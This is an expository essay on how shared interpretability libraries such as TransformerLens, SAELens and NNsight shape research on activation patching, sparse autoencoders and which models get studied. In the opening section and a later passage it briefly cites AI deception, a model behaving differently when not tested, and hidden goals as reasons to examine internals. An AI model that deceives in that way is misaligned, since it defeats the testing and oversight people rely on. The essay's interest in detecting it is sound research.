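# How shared interpretability libraries shape which research questions get asked

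## The libraries, the two methods and the question

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal computations, whereas behavioural testing looks only at which outputs follow from which inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural testing is not enough because engineers write the learning procedure but not what the model learns from it. Many researchers hope that examining a model's internals will expose dangerous behaviour, such as deception, that the model does not show in tests.

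Few interpretability researchers write all their own software. Many rely on a handful of free libraries, chiefly TransformerLens, from 2022, and SAELens, from 2024. Over the same years, activation patching and the analysis of sparse autoencoders became common ways to study the internals of language models. The libraries may have contributed to this, because software that makes one kind of experiment easy makes others seem harder by comparison.

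### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model often used in interpretability papers, has 12 layers, about 80 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers.

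The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 Small has 12 per layer, move information between token positions. The other main component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Because components only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the components have written so far. Barez and colleagues count this among the reasons why transformers suit mechanistic analysis, since a researcher can split the result into each component's contribution. A rescaling step between the components, called layer normalisation, complicates the sum slightly, and researchers usually fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

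At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. To study one behaviour, researchers often reduce these thousands of scores to a logit difference, which is the score for the right next token minus the score for a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", the right token is "John" and the natural wrong one is "Mary".

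An activation is a vector of numbers that the network computes at one point while it processes an input. Researchers with a copy of the model can read an activation by saving it for study, or change it by overwriting it mid-run so that the rest of the computation uses the altered value. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, ablates a single attention head in GPT-2 Small's first layer. On the one sentence he tries, the model's average prediction error rises from 4.00 to 5.45.

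Reading a model's activations and changing them can give quite different answers. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for where Pythia-6.9B, a mid-sized open model, keeps track of gender in sentences like "Sarah walked because she". Their probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from activations, reached 100% accuracy at almost every place they tried. When they changed activations and checked whether the pronoun flipped, far fewer places mattered. A probe can detect information that the model carries but never uses for the task.

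### Activation patching and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, to see how much the output changes. In Nanda's example, the second prompt is the milk sentence with John instead of Mary doing the giving, which changes the right answer. If replacing one activation switches the answer from one name to the other, that place in the network probably carried the information about who was giving. Researchers use such results to propose circuits, sets of components that they claim carry out one behaviour together. The method requires a behaviour that the researcher can already name and score.

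A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such starting point. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, ideally standing for one concept, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. One feature from GPT-2 Small seems to respond to Star Wars. The set is large because, under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The SAEs on the model page *GPT2 Small SAEs* have about 25,000 features each for activations of 768 numbers. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and that many of the features SAEs extract may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

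Besides patching and SAEs, Barez and colleagues treat decoding activations into plain language as a mainstream approach, and they call probes one of the most widely used tools of all. The case for calling patching and SAEs a default rests partly on how people describe them. Nanda's introduction to the library lists patching among the "standard techniques" that a recommended tutorial covers, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues call SAEs "a popular technique" in *SAEBench*. These descriptions come from people who build or teach the tools, and they can't replace a count of papers.

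### The libraries

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He recalls on the project page that there was plenty of good free software for using or training models but very little for studying their internals. He took much of the design from Garcon, a tool that Anthropic's researchers had built for their own use. The central feature of TransformerLens is the hook point, a named place in the model where the user can read or replace an activation. Nanda's stated principle was to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible.

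For most of its life, TransformerLens was a reimplementation, meaning that its developers rewrote each supported model inside the library in one common form. The version of 17 April 2026 is mainly a wrapper, a library that adds access points to a model's original code. Larson (2026), the library's new primary maintainer, announced this version in *TransformerLens 3.0*. The older way of loading models still works, but Larson wants new projects to use the wrapper.

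Bloom and Chanin maintain SAELens, which they present in *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (2024). It lets researchers train SAEs or download ones that others have trained. TransformerLens briefly contained its own SAE code, until Bryce Meyer announced its removal in *TransformerLens 2.0* and directed users to SAELens. The SAELens documentation describes a deep integration with TransformerLens, though SAEs from SAELens also run with other software.

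Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up features, see the texts that activate them and test new texts. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it was a game, and players wrote over 10,000 explanations of neurons. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how the site dropped the game in early 2024 and, under Joseph Bloom's direction, turned to serving interpretability researchers. The site announced that its new focus would be SAEs. Lin released the code on 31 March 2025, along with data on 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar units. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes later tools for tracing circuits and for viewing a model that OpenAI trained to have few active weights.

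The other three libraries came from dissatisfaction with existing tools. At Stanford, Wu and colleagues released pyvene in March 2024 because they found the existing libraries hard to extend and mostly limited to transformers. A pyvene user describes an intervention in a configuration file that others can download, and can also apply it to recurrent and convolutional networks. NNsight dates from 2023 and comes from a group centred on Northeastern University. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, who published *NNsight and NDIF* in July 2024, designed it so that a researcher can write an experiment on a laptop and send it to a shared server, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which holds models too large for most laboratories to run. The most recent library is nnterp, a thin layer on top of NNsight. Dumas (2025, *nnterp*) wrote it because model code names the same parts differently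 (GPT-2's layers are "transformer.h", LLaMA's are "model.layers"), so an experiment written for one model would not run on another.

### The streetlight effect and monoculture

The streetlight effect is the habit of studying what is easy to see instead of what one needs to know. It is named after a joke about a man who drops his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. The choice of models in interpretability research is a likely example. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open model that each one studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, even though far stronger open models were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering obstacles are part of the reason.

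They were also introducing software meant to remove those obstacles, and they drew their papers from a single earlier survey. A small model can also be the right choice for studying how transformers in general do something. So the figure is good evidence of what researchers find easy to study, but weaker evidence that they are missing what matters.

A field is a methodological monoculture when most of it relies on the same few methods, so that their errors are shared. Twenty papers that agree because they share a faulty method count for little more than one. Dumas reports a small case of shared error, in software rather than method. Many experiments run on models from Hugging Face's Transformers package. From version 4.54 on, the layers of Qwen and Llama models in that package returned the activations directly instead of a bundle with the activations as its first item. Code that took the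 first item would now take the activations for the first text in the batch and drop the rest, possibly without any error message. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His own library's automatic checks caught it on the first day. Such checks would be much less likely to catch an error in what a method assumes about networks.

A field can have a streetlight problem without a monoculture, for example if it uses ten different methods but runs them all on GPT-2 Small. Shared infrastructure also doesn't have to entrench a method. When the Neuronpedia team announced its turn to SAEs, it argued that if SAEs turn out to be no good, hosting them publicly should help researchers find that out sooner.

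### What a library can change

The most obvious effect of shared libraries is that experiments take less work. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result of a well-known paper on where GPT-2 XL stores facts in about 20 lines of code. When an experiment takes an afternoon instead of a week, more people will try it, including some who had no particular reason to choose it over another.

A library can also affect whether a result is valid. Dumas points out that reimplemented models may differ subtly from the originals. The older TransformerLens also applied weight processing by default, rewriting a model's weights on loading so that the outputs stayed the same but the activations became easier to analyse. Two researchers using different libraries could then get different numbers for what they thought was the same activation.

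The last effect is on what newcomers think research is. On his page, Nanda tells beginners that the bar for entry is low, that they can solve important problems with a small model in an online notebook, and that there is a course, written in TransformerLens, with plenty of code to copy. This helps people without a laboratory, but someone who learns the subject this way may come to think of interpretability as the set of things the course teaches, and other questions may never occur to her. Researchers can time an experiment or run it in two libraries, but this effect is the hardest to document because there is no record of the experiments that students did not think of.

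None of this establishes that the libraries made the two methods common, and there are three rival explanations. One is that researchers chose patching and SAEs because the software made them easy to use, and would have chosen differently if something else had been as easy.

Another explanation is that the methods became popular because of the ideas behind them, and people wrote the libraries because they already wanted to use them. Patching gives causal evidence that probes do not, as the pronoun experiment showed, and Wu and colleagues trace it to papers from 2020, before TransformerLens existed. SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out, and they address the difficulty of interpreting single neurons.

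The third explanation concerns people and incentives. A small group of researchers is involved in several of these projects. Bloom is named with Nanda in the citation for TransformerLens, co-maintains SAELens, steered Neuronpedia towards researchers, trained under Nanda in a mentoring programme called MATS, and asked Meyer to take over TransformerLens. Nanda, Bloom, Chanin and Lin are among the people behind SAEBench, a test suite for SAEs. If a few well-connected researchers favour a method, they may both build its software and supervise the students who use it. A student with a few months to produce a result has good reason to pick a project that her mentor knows how to finish.

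Under all three accounts, use of the two methods would rise after the libraries appeared, so the rise alone is not evidence for one account over another. Better evidence would come from a method based on a good idea but lacking convenient software, or from one with convenient software that few people adopted.

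## How named access points make activation patching quick

### How a hook point works

In TransformerLens, every activation has a name. The residual stream entering layer 5 is `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre`, and the attention pattern of layer 0, which records how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, is `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. To change an activation, a researcher writes a short function and gives it to the library along with the activation's name. When the model computes that activation, the library passes it to the function, replaces it with whatever the function returns, and continues the run. The function can contain any Python code, as long as any array it returns has the right shape. If it returns nothing and edits nothing, the activation stays the same, so researchers also use these functions to read activations without changing them.

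PyTorch, the general-purpose software that most of these models run on, has its own hooks, but they can edit only what goes into a layer or what comes out of it. An attention pattern usually exists only partway through a layer's calculation, so a researcher who wanted to edit it would have to rewrite part of the layer. In TransformerLens' *Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda calls PyTorch's hooks underrated but "incredibly janky". They also stay attached until someone removes them, so a forgotten hook keeps altering later runs. TransformerLens has a command that attaches a hook for a single run and then removes it, though an error partway through can still leave the hook attached.

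Another command runs the model once and saves every activation under its name. Activation patching needs only these two operations, since the researcher saves activations from one run and writes one of them into another run. In Nanda's demo, the patching function looks up the saved value by the name of the hook point it is attached to, so the same few lines work at every layer and the researcher can test a different place by changing the name.

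The 2026 wrapper keeps this system. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the new names and the shape of the array at each one. For example, the stream entering layer 5 is now `blocks.5.hook_in`. Old names still work as aliases. At least one entry is confusing, because the list describes `attn.hook_out` both as the output of the attention layer and as the residual stream after attention. These vectors differ because the stream also contains everything earlier layers added.

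Nanda also writes in the notebook that he wants results soon after ideas because he finds very short feedback loops among the most fun parts of this research, compared with ordinary machine learning, and he wants the work to feel like play. How well a library achieves this depends on how much of an experiment the user still has to write, which for patching is very little.

### The John and Mary sweep

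Nanda's worked example uses GPT-2 Small and two prompts. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives away a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives it away, so the next word should be "Mary". The example measures the logit difference at the last token, which is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". It is 4.276 on the clean prompt, so the model gives "John" about 72 times the probability of "Mary". On the corrupted prompt it is −2.738, so "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John".

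Nanda then runs the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the residual stream at the start of one layer, at one token position, with its value from the clean run. He converts the resulting logit difference into a score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. If a patch produced a logit difference of 1.5, the score would be (1.5 + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738), or 0.60. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, because a patch can move the logit difference outside the range between the two prompts' values.

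To locate the information, Nanda repeats this for every layer and position. The prompt is 17 tokens long, including the start marker the library adds, so a sweep over 12 layers takes 204 patched runs, plus one run for each prompt. The sweep produces a grid with one score per patched run.

In the early layers, only the giver's name matters. The information stays at that position until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token, where the model uses it to predict the next word. Many of the scores are known in advance. The ten positions before the giver's name are identical in both prompts, and a transformer like GPT-2 computes each position using only that token and earlier ones, so 120 of the 204 runs must score 0. Overwriting the giver's name at the start of layer 0 must score exactly 1, because that token is the only difference between the prompts. These cells are useful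 for checking that the code works. The researcher learns about the model from the layers where the effect leaves one position and appears at another.

A finer search is still practical on a model this size. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head's output takes 144 runs, or 2,448 if the researcher patches each of the 17 positions separately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with coarse patches to the residual stream, moving on to finer components, and ending with path patching. Path patching changes only what one component passes to one other component, which lets a researcher tell whether the first affects the output through the second or directly.

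### Which questions fit

The demo code copies position 11 of one run into position 11 of the other, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. The code that computes the logit difference looks up each answer as a single token and raises an error if the answer takes more than one. A hook function can contain any code, so researchers don't have to work within these limits, but those who copy the example will also copy its limits.

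Hook points also make some parts of a model easier to patch than others. Their names cover parts of the transformer architecture, such as layers, heads and MLPs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these parts with directions in a model's activations, which often match human concepts better but which researchers can find only with an extra tool, such as a trained classifier or an autoencoder. A user can patch along a direction at a hook point, but she has to supply the direction herself.

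*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested the method on behaviours that suit it: recalling facts, the John and Mary task, choosing a year later than a given one, completing Python documentation, and arithmetic. All of these have short answers that a program can check. Even for these tasks, matching prompts take some work. Zhang and Nanda had to build a set of 145 pairs for factual recall, and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, got only 49.0% of those prompts right.

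Activation patching works badly for behaviours spread over many tokens, such as flattery, a change of tone or a plan that unfolds over several steps. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model flatters the user over a 300-token answer. She can't measure flattery from a single next token, so she would have to generate a whole answer for each patch and find some way to score it. The demo's 204 patched runs would become 61,200 steps of text generation. The patched answer may also diverge from the original within a few words, after which position 40 in one text no longer corresponds to position 40 in the other.

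A researcher can work around this by turning the question into a choice between two fixed answers. Heimersheim and Nanda mention multiple-choice answers as one thing a logit difference can compare. A question about how a model decides to refuse a request could become a question about whether its first word is "Sure" or "Sorry". That may be a fair substitute, but it's a different question, and a researcher can easily forget she made the swap.

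Some questions have no natural contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result only identifies activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that work out that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has some goal that nobody has thought of can't write a second prompt, because she would need to know the goal to vary it.

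These restrictions come mainly from patching itself, which is older than TransformerLens and can be done with other libraries. TransformerLens made patching with two short matching prompts take only a few lines of code, but researchers still have to write a good deal of their own code to study long text.

### What a patching score depends on

The results of a quick patching experiment can be easy to misread, because a patch that leaves the output unchanged doesn't prove that the relevant information was somewhere else. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability methods for non-experts, gives that simple reading, but Heimersheim and Nanda explain why it doesn't follow. Suppose the model gives the right answer only if components A and B both carry the right information. If a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores only A, B is still wrong, so the output doesn't change.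 The same happens if she restores only B. She would wrongly conclude that neither component matters.

Patching in the other direction would have caught this. If she runs the clean prompt and overwrites either A or B with its corrupted value, the behaviour breaks. But if either component is enough on its own, the results reverse. Restoring A or B then brings the answer back, while corrupting only one has no effect because the other is still enough. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two procedures denoising (clean values into the corrupted run) and noising (corrupted values into the clean run). Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Nanda's demo only does denoising, so someone who uses it as a template will tend to miss components that work only in combination.

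The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. The demo's two prompts differ both in which name is the right answer and in whether that name came first or second in the sentence, so a researcher can't tell from a high score whether an activation carries "John" or "the first name mentioned". Heimersheim and Nanda list alternatives that separate the two. Swapping the order of the names as well, so that the corrupted prompt runs "Mary and John … John", changes the right name but keeps its place in the sentence. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones is better for finding every component involved, but gives less information about what each one does.

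Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter. In GPT-2 Small, they patched the output of each head over 500 versions of the John and Mary prompt and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task that includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they altered the second mention of the giver, but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the first mentions of the two names. The demo's corrupted prompt also alters the second mention of the giver, so a newcomer who reused it for a sweep over heads would probably miss most of the name movers.

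Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps a word for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The other adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, which needs no matching prompt. The noise method came from a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on where GPT-2 XL stores facts, whose main result the pyvene team reproduced in about 20 lines. Meng and colleagues had found a clear peak in the MLP layers of the early-to-middle part of the model. Zhang and Nanda found the peak again with noise, around layer 16, but it was barely visible with word swaps. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

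Noise may damage the model in ways unrelated to the fact in question. On clean John and Mary prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they attended to the new correct name in the same way, but after noise their attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored a group of heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They offer this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend word swaps wherever possible. They don't claim that results obtained with noise are false, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps produced the sharper peak. They still recommend noise as a fallback when a researcher can't write a matching prompt, so questions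 poorly suited to patching also get the less reliable form of it.

Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Restoring them together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers. A single layer showed only a weak peak. The layers may work together, in which case the larger effect is real, but it is an effect of the group and poor evidence about any one layer.

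The metric can change the conclusion too. Meng and colleagues had argued that the model looks up a fact at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower"). Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching there with the effect at the subject's middle tokens. With noise, the last token's effect was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens when measured by the probability of the right answer. When measured by the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more. With word swaps, the last token had the larger effect on both metrics, but the ratio was 4.33 for probability and only 1.22 for logit difference.

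This is partly because probability doesn't rise evenly with the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two such heads in the John and Mary task. After a word swap, the right name's probability is only about 0.03, so a harmful head can't lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold, but that head was detected using the logit difference.

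Both papers therefore favour the logit difference, which the demo uses, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can make damage to the model look like an improvement. The corrupted run strongly prefers the wrong answer, and a patch that simply damages the model weakens that preference. In the demo, a patch that wiped out any preference between John and Mary would give a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.39, which a researcher could easily report as a partial recovery of the right answer. Researchers can catch this by looking at the scores for each name separately and computing several metrics, which takes little compute next to running the model.

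### Components that cover for one another

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that a component is often important even when removing it hardly changes the output. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much every later layer contributed to the top answer before and after.

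When researchers removed an attention layer from the Chinchilla model, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers that normally suppress the top answer also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, had caused them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

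Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect outside factual prompts. They removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text from their training data, including a million tokens for the Pythia models. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next token. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. They found such repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair overshot and the model did better without the head.

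Layer normalisation, a rescaling step that interpretability researchers often treat as a technicality, may account for 30% of the repair. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, including the other components' support for the right answer. This can happen without any other component taking over the head's job.

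Self-repair mostly makes components look less important than they are, and the distortion is worst for noising and ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda are fairly relaxed about it, because if a backup restores 0.7 of an effect, the remaining 0.3 is usually still visible. That holds for large effects. McGrath and colleagues worry more about automated searches, which rank components by how much damage their removal does and so misjudge their importance in the intact network. A researcher could remove components in pairs to expose the backups, but GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so this takes much more work than the short loop needed to test single heads.

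Patching can also make something irrelevant look important. Researchers often patch only part of an activation, such as a single direction that they think represents a concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's output as the researcher predicted, but do so by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The researcher would conclude that she had found where the model keeps the concept, when she had only found a way to imitate its effect. Makelov and colleagues don't think this makes the technique unusable, but they argue that a researcher needs more evidence than a successful patch to claim she has found the right direction.

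Nanda co-wrote four of the papers that describe these problems, so the people who made patching easy have also been among its most active critics, and library users can easily find their advice. Following it is slower than running the demo, because it requires patching in both directions, trying several corrupted prompts and metrics, and checking for backup components.

### How stable the circuits are

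These pitfalls all concern what a researcher may conclude from one set of results. Whether she would get the same results with slightly different data is a separate question. Barez and colleagues point to several recent papers that ask for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether circuit results can be reproduced when the data changes slightly.

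Méloux and colleagues studied three standard tasks: the John and Mary task, choosing the verb that agrees with a noun, and choosing a later year. They used GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and scored the connections between components, called edges. Exact patching of every edge on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use attribution methods, which estimate the effects of many patches at once from the model's gradients. Méloux and colleagues first computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small. The score of a typical edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its average. With the fastest estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. A score from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how important an edge is in general, especially when the score is estimated this way.

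To measure how much the final circuits changed, they drew 100 new datasets from the original by picking prompts at random with replacement (bootstrapping) and searched for a circuit in each. They scored the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of edges the two share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0. The average over all models and tasks was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The lower score for bootstrapping is a little strange, since newly generated datasets also contain different prompts. It suggests that something about bootstrapping itself, perhaps the repeated prompts, accounts for part of the instability. Circuits from the Llama models were less consistent than those from GPT-2 Small, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to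 learn the method on small models and then scale it up.

The search settings made an even larger difference. On the later-year task in the instruction-trained Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was better by the usual test of quality. In earlier work, Méloux and colleagues had argued that several incompatible explanations can satisfy the field's criteria equally well. They caution that instability is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because some of the variation may come from small datasets and rough estimates.

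Some of the other results are weaker evidence. In the same model, the circuits for the John and Mary task had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. It's not surprising that circuits which fail this often also differ from one another, and a careful researcher would not have published them. Méloux and colleagues also relied mostly on one family of attribution methods. They argue that any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off will have the same problem. This is plausible, but they have not shown it for the slower, manual work that produced the original John and Mary circuit. They also did not test open-ended text, where nobody knows how stable circuits would be.

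They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Because these methods average a score over prompts, a researcher who saves the score for each prompt can do this check without running the model again, by drawing new samples from the saved scores and selecting a circuit from each.

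## How model loading decides which networks are studied

OpenAI released GPT-2 Small, the model in the John and Mary sweep, in 2019. A researcher who wants to run the same sweep on a newer model must first load it into her library. Before version 3, TransformerLens could load a model only if someone had already rewritten its architecture by hand. If nobody had, she could wait, rewrite it herself, switch libraries or study a different model.

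### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens contained a single general-purpose transformer, and loading any supported model meant converting its original weights into that transformer's format. All models then had the same parts under the same names, so a patching function written for GPT-2 also ran on Llama. In TransformerLens' migration guide, the developers call this design "beautiful in theory", but contributors had to reproduce each new architecture's calculations inside the library, and any small difference from the original could cause a bug.

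The conversion also took time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed several libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, and NNsight took 6.0. Once the model was in memory, patching a batch of 32 John and Mary prompts took about 0.33 seconds in both. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, found that the conversion also needs extra memory, and that this problem gets worse with larger models. Few researchers would choose a different model to save 15 seconds, so the manual work on each new architecture probably had much more influence on which models they studied.

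NNsight wraps a PyTorch network's original code and gives users the input and output of every module, so researchers can study a new model without anyone rewriting it first. But users' code has to refer to modules by whatever names the model's developers chose, so Dumas wrote nnterp, which uses the same names for every supported model. The output of layer 5, for example, is always `layers_output[5]`. Someone still has to give nnterp a short list of the module names in each architecture, but nobody has to rewrite the model. Dumas gives the number of supported architecture families as 16 in one part of his paper and 21 in another.

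Wrapping makes it harder to reach activations that exist only partway through a module, such as the attention pattern. The older TransformerLens had a hook point for the attention pattern in every model because its developers wrote the attention code themselves. nnterp has to find the variable that holds the pattern in the original code, which can fail if the model's developers rename that variable. The user also has to switch the model to a slower version of its attention code. Dumas lists four kinds of model for which this access doesn't work yet, including gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and leaves access to the activations inside MLPs for future work. A researcher using nnterp can therefore patch whole layers in many recent models but may find it harder to study the attention pattern of a single head.

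### The 2026 bridge

Larson writes that adding models was the "single biggest pain point" in versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens. Support lagged behind the field, and users opened more and more requests for particular models. The requests are direct evidence that people wanted to study models the library couldn't load, but we can't tell from them what those people did next. Some may simply have run the experiment in NNsight.

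The wrapper in version 3, called TransformerBridge, runs the original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, so contributors no longer have to reimplement each model. For each architecture, they instead write an adapter, a piece of code that identifies which parts of the original are the embedding, the attention layers, the MLPs and so on. The library then attaches the same hook points to those parts in every model. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapters.

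By Larson's count, TransformerLens supported about two dozen model families at the 2.0 release, and the bridge launched in April 2026 with 48 architectures and 9,000 models. By June 2026, its project page listed more than 50 families. The number of models grew far more than the number of architectures. Meyer, who designed much of the bridge, said in a progress update on the funding site Manifund that version 2 supported 200 models. One adapter works for all models with the same architecture, so the 48 adapters cover an average of almost 190 models each, and many of these are presumably close relatives. The rough doubling in architectures is therefore the more useful figure for a researcher who wants to compare different kinds of network.

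The developers also haven't checked all of these models. During the beta, Meyer described the bridge's support for almost 5,000 models as "hypothetical". According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, the team is still verifying models and tests their text quality only in English. Those tests wouldn't catch a Hindi model that loads without errors but produces worse text than the original.

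Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) built *MURANO*, a framework for chaining interpretability experiments, on nnterp and NNsight. They still describe TransformerLens as limited by the need to support each architecture separately. This criticism applies less to the bridge than to older versions, but someone still has to write an adapter for any architecture that lacks one.

The bridge launched without the old loader's setting for splitting a model across several GPUs. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. The bridge can accept a model already loaded with Hugging Face's own software, which may be a workaround, but Larson writes that the team still has to test and document the process. Researchers can also use the old loader, but it supports far fewer architectures.

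Support for state-space models is also incomplete. These models, the best known of which is Mamba, carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Hybrid models combine the two approaches. Larson describes the first adapters for state-space and hybrid models as rough proofs of concept. The Mamba adapters reproduce the original outputs exactly and have 81 tests of their own, but the main verification suite doesn't cover them because it was written for models built like transformers. The developers say they will return to this if hybrid models become a priority or a user asks for it. That's a sensible way for a small team to spend its time, but people who don't use the library for Mamba are unlikely to ask for better support.

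Researchers have studied Mamba without this support. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) used a separate library, MambaLens, with hook points for Mamba's own parts, such as the convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Its results centre on layer 39 of 48, which uses its convolution to shift information about the names forward by one position. So researchers can still study a question without an adapter, though in this case someone first had to build a library.

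They also took the John and Mary task, known technically as indirect object identification, from work on GPT-2 Small, along with most of their methods, including ablation and automated circuit searches. This makes the two architectures easier to compare, but it favours questions about whether Mamba does what a transformer does over questions about what only Mamba does. TransformerLens' Mamba-2 adapter similarly favours comparison with transformers, since it can compute an attention-like matrix.

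### Which models researchers have studied

The NNsight survey is the main attempt to measure the large gap between the models that exist and the models that researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed surveys, tutorials, software reports, papers without experiments and anything from before 2019. They also removed papers that studied only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers, which left 184 papers. If a paper's largest model had no MMLU score, they used the score of a model of similar size.

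As the opening section reported, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 used models that score below 40%. The survey also found that the median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The survey probably understates how much interpretability research uses small models, because it recorded only the largest model in each paper and left out papers that used only custom models, many of which are tiny. Because of these exclusions, it also cannot show whether researchers neglected other architectures. Part of the 60.6% may reflect ordinary delay, since a paper from spring 2023 may describe work that began before the better open models came out.

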